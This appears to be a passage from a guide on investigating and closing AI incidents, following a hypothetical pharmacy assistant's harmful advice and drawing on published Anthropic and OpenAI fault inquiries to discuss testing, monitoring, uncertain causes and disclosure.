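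If Codex starts mentioning goblins again when someone removes the instruction against them, the instruction was working, but the habit is still in the model. In that case, the patch contained the problem without removing its cause.

Some faults can't be reproduced on demand. The compiler bug at Anthropic appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran nearby and whether debugging tools were on. The company never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway. That was a sensible precaution because reversing the change had little downside, but it doesn't establish that Sonnet 4 had the bug.

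The last test is ordinary use, where the pharmacy counts harmful answers because counting injuries would take far longer. Suppose the pharmacist marks 20 relevant conversations a day, again without knowing their dates. If none of the 300 conversations marked over 15 days contains a harmful answer, the pharmacy can be about 95% confident that the rate of harmful answers is below 1%.

The observation period should also include events that could bring the harm back, such as a new model version, an edited prompt or the next time the software summarises old notes. Chen and colleagues found little research that tests repairs after an agent has started learning again. A memory that is clean after the repair can become unsafe later if the software rebuilds the bad note from an old conversation. The pharmacy should therefore run Ruth's case as a test before every release. After the character fault,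 Anthropic similarly added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

It is easy to declare a fix complete too early. On September 9, 2025, Anthropic marked two of its serving faults as resolved in its public status log. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second fault. According to its later account, the routing fix had fully reached the company's own platform by September 16. Anthropic kept the overall incident open for monitoring until September 17, which allowed it to correct itself.

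### Closing with several causes or none

An investigation can close without identifying a single cause. The pharmacy can record that the new model, the outdated notes and the line about reassurance all contributed, and that most of the harm occurred only when all three were present. It can close the case once each component has an owner and a tested repair. If the developer had retired the old model before the replays, the pharmacy could still establish what the memory and prompt contributed, and list the effect of the update as unknown.

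Closing a case without an established cause requires more caution. The harm should have stayed below a limit the pharmacy set in advance, and for long enough to be meaningful evidence. The pharmacy should also have tested every plausible component it could reach, listed those it couldn't, and written down what would reopen the case, such as a single new harmful answer after a model update.

OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes an investigation that found no single main cause. Users had complained that Codex had been getting worse since around the launch of a new model on September 15, 2025. OpenAI saw no clear problem in its own use or its main product figures, and announced a full investigation only in late October. A dedicated group then spent a week proposing explanations and testing them one by one.

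The group found several small faults. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the company removed it. Long sessions were a bigger concern. When a conversation nearly fills the space available to the model, Codex replaces it with a summary, and tests showed that results got worse with each replacement. A bug also made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also connected more outside tools over time, which made their setups more complex.

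The rejected explanations are as useful as the faults, because anyone who investigates a later decline can start from them instead of repeating the work. Tests ruled out two months of prompt changes and the web-search feature as causes. The engineers also found two extra line breaks in the text sent to the model and concluded that these made no difference.

The evidence that the repairs worked is weaker. OpenAI removed more than 60 software switches during the inquiry and changed several other things, so it would be hard to credit a later improvement to any one change. It also published its account before some of the fixes had reached users, and did not report a fall in complaints. The first inquiry ended on October 31, but the company sensibly kept a permanent team on the problem.

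When the pharmacy closes Ruth's case, it should give her a plain account of what happened, what it changed in her stored memory and what it couldn't check. Chen and colleagues recommend such a record and a way for the user to challenge it. The pharmacy should also inform customers who received similar advice, even if they weren't hurt.

The model developer needs the replay results because it can test whether other integrators' products have the same combination of reassuring prompts and old notes. In return, the pharmacy should ask for notice of future updates, because an integrator that doesn't know about an update can't rerun its tests in time. OpenAI admitted that it didn't proactively announce the GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes gave too little detail.

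Any authority that received an early report should get the final findings, including the causes that remain uncertain. If the pharmacy first blamed the model update, it should send the correction to everyone who heard that explanation. Another pharmacy may have returned to the old model because of that explanation and left its customers' outdated notes in place.
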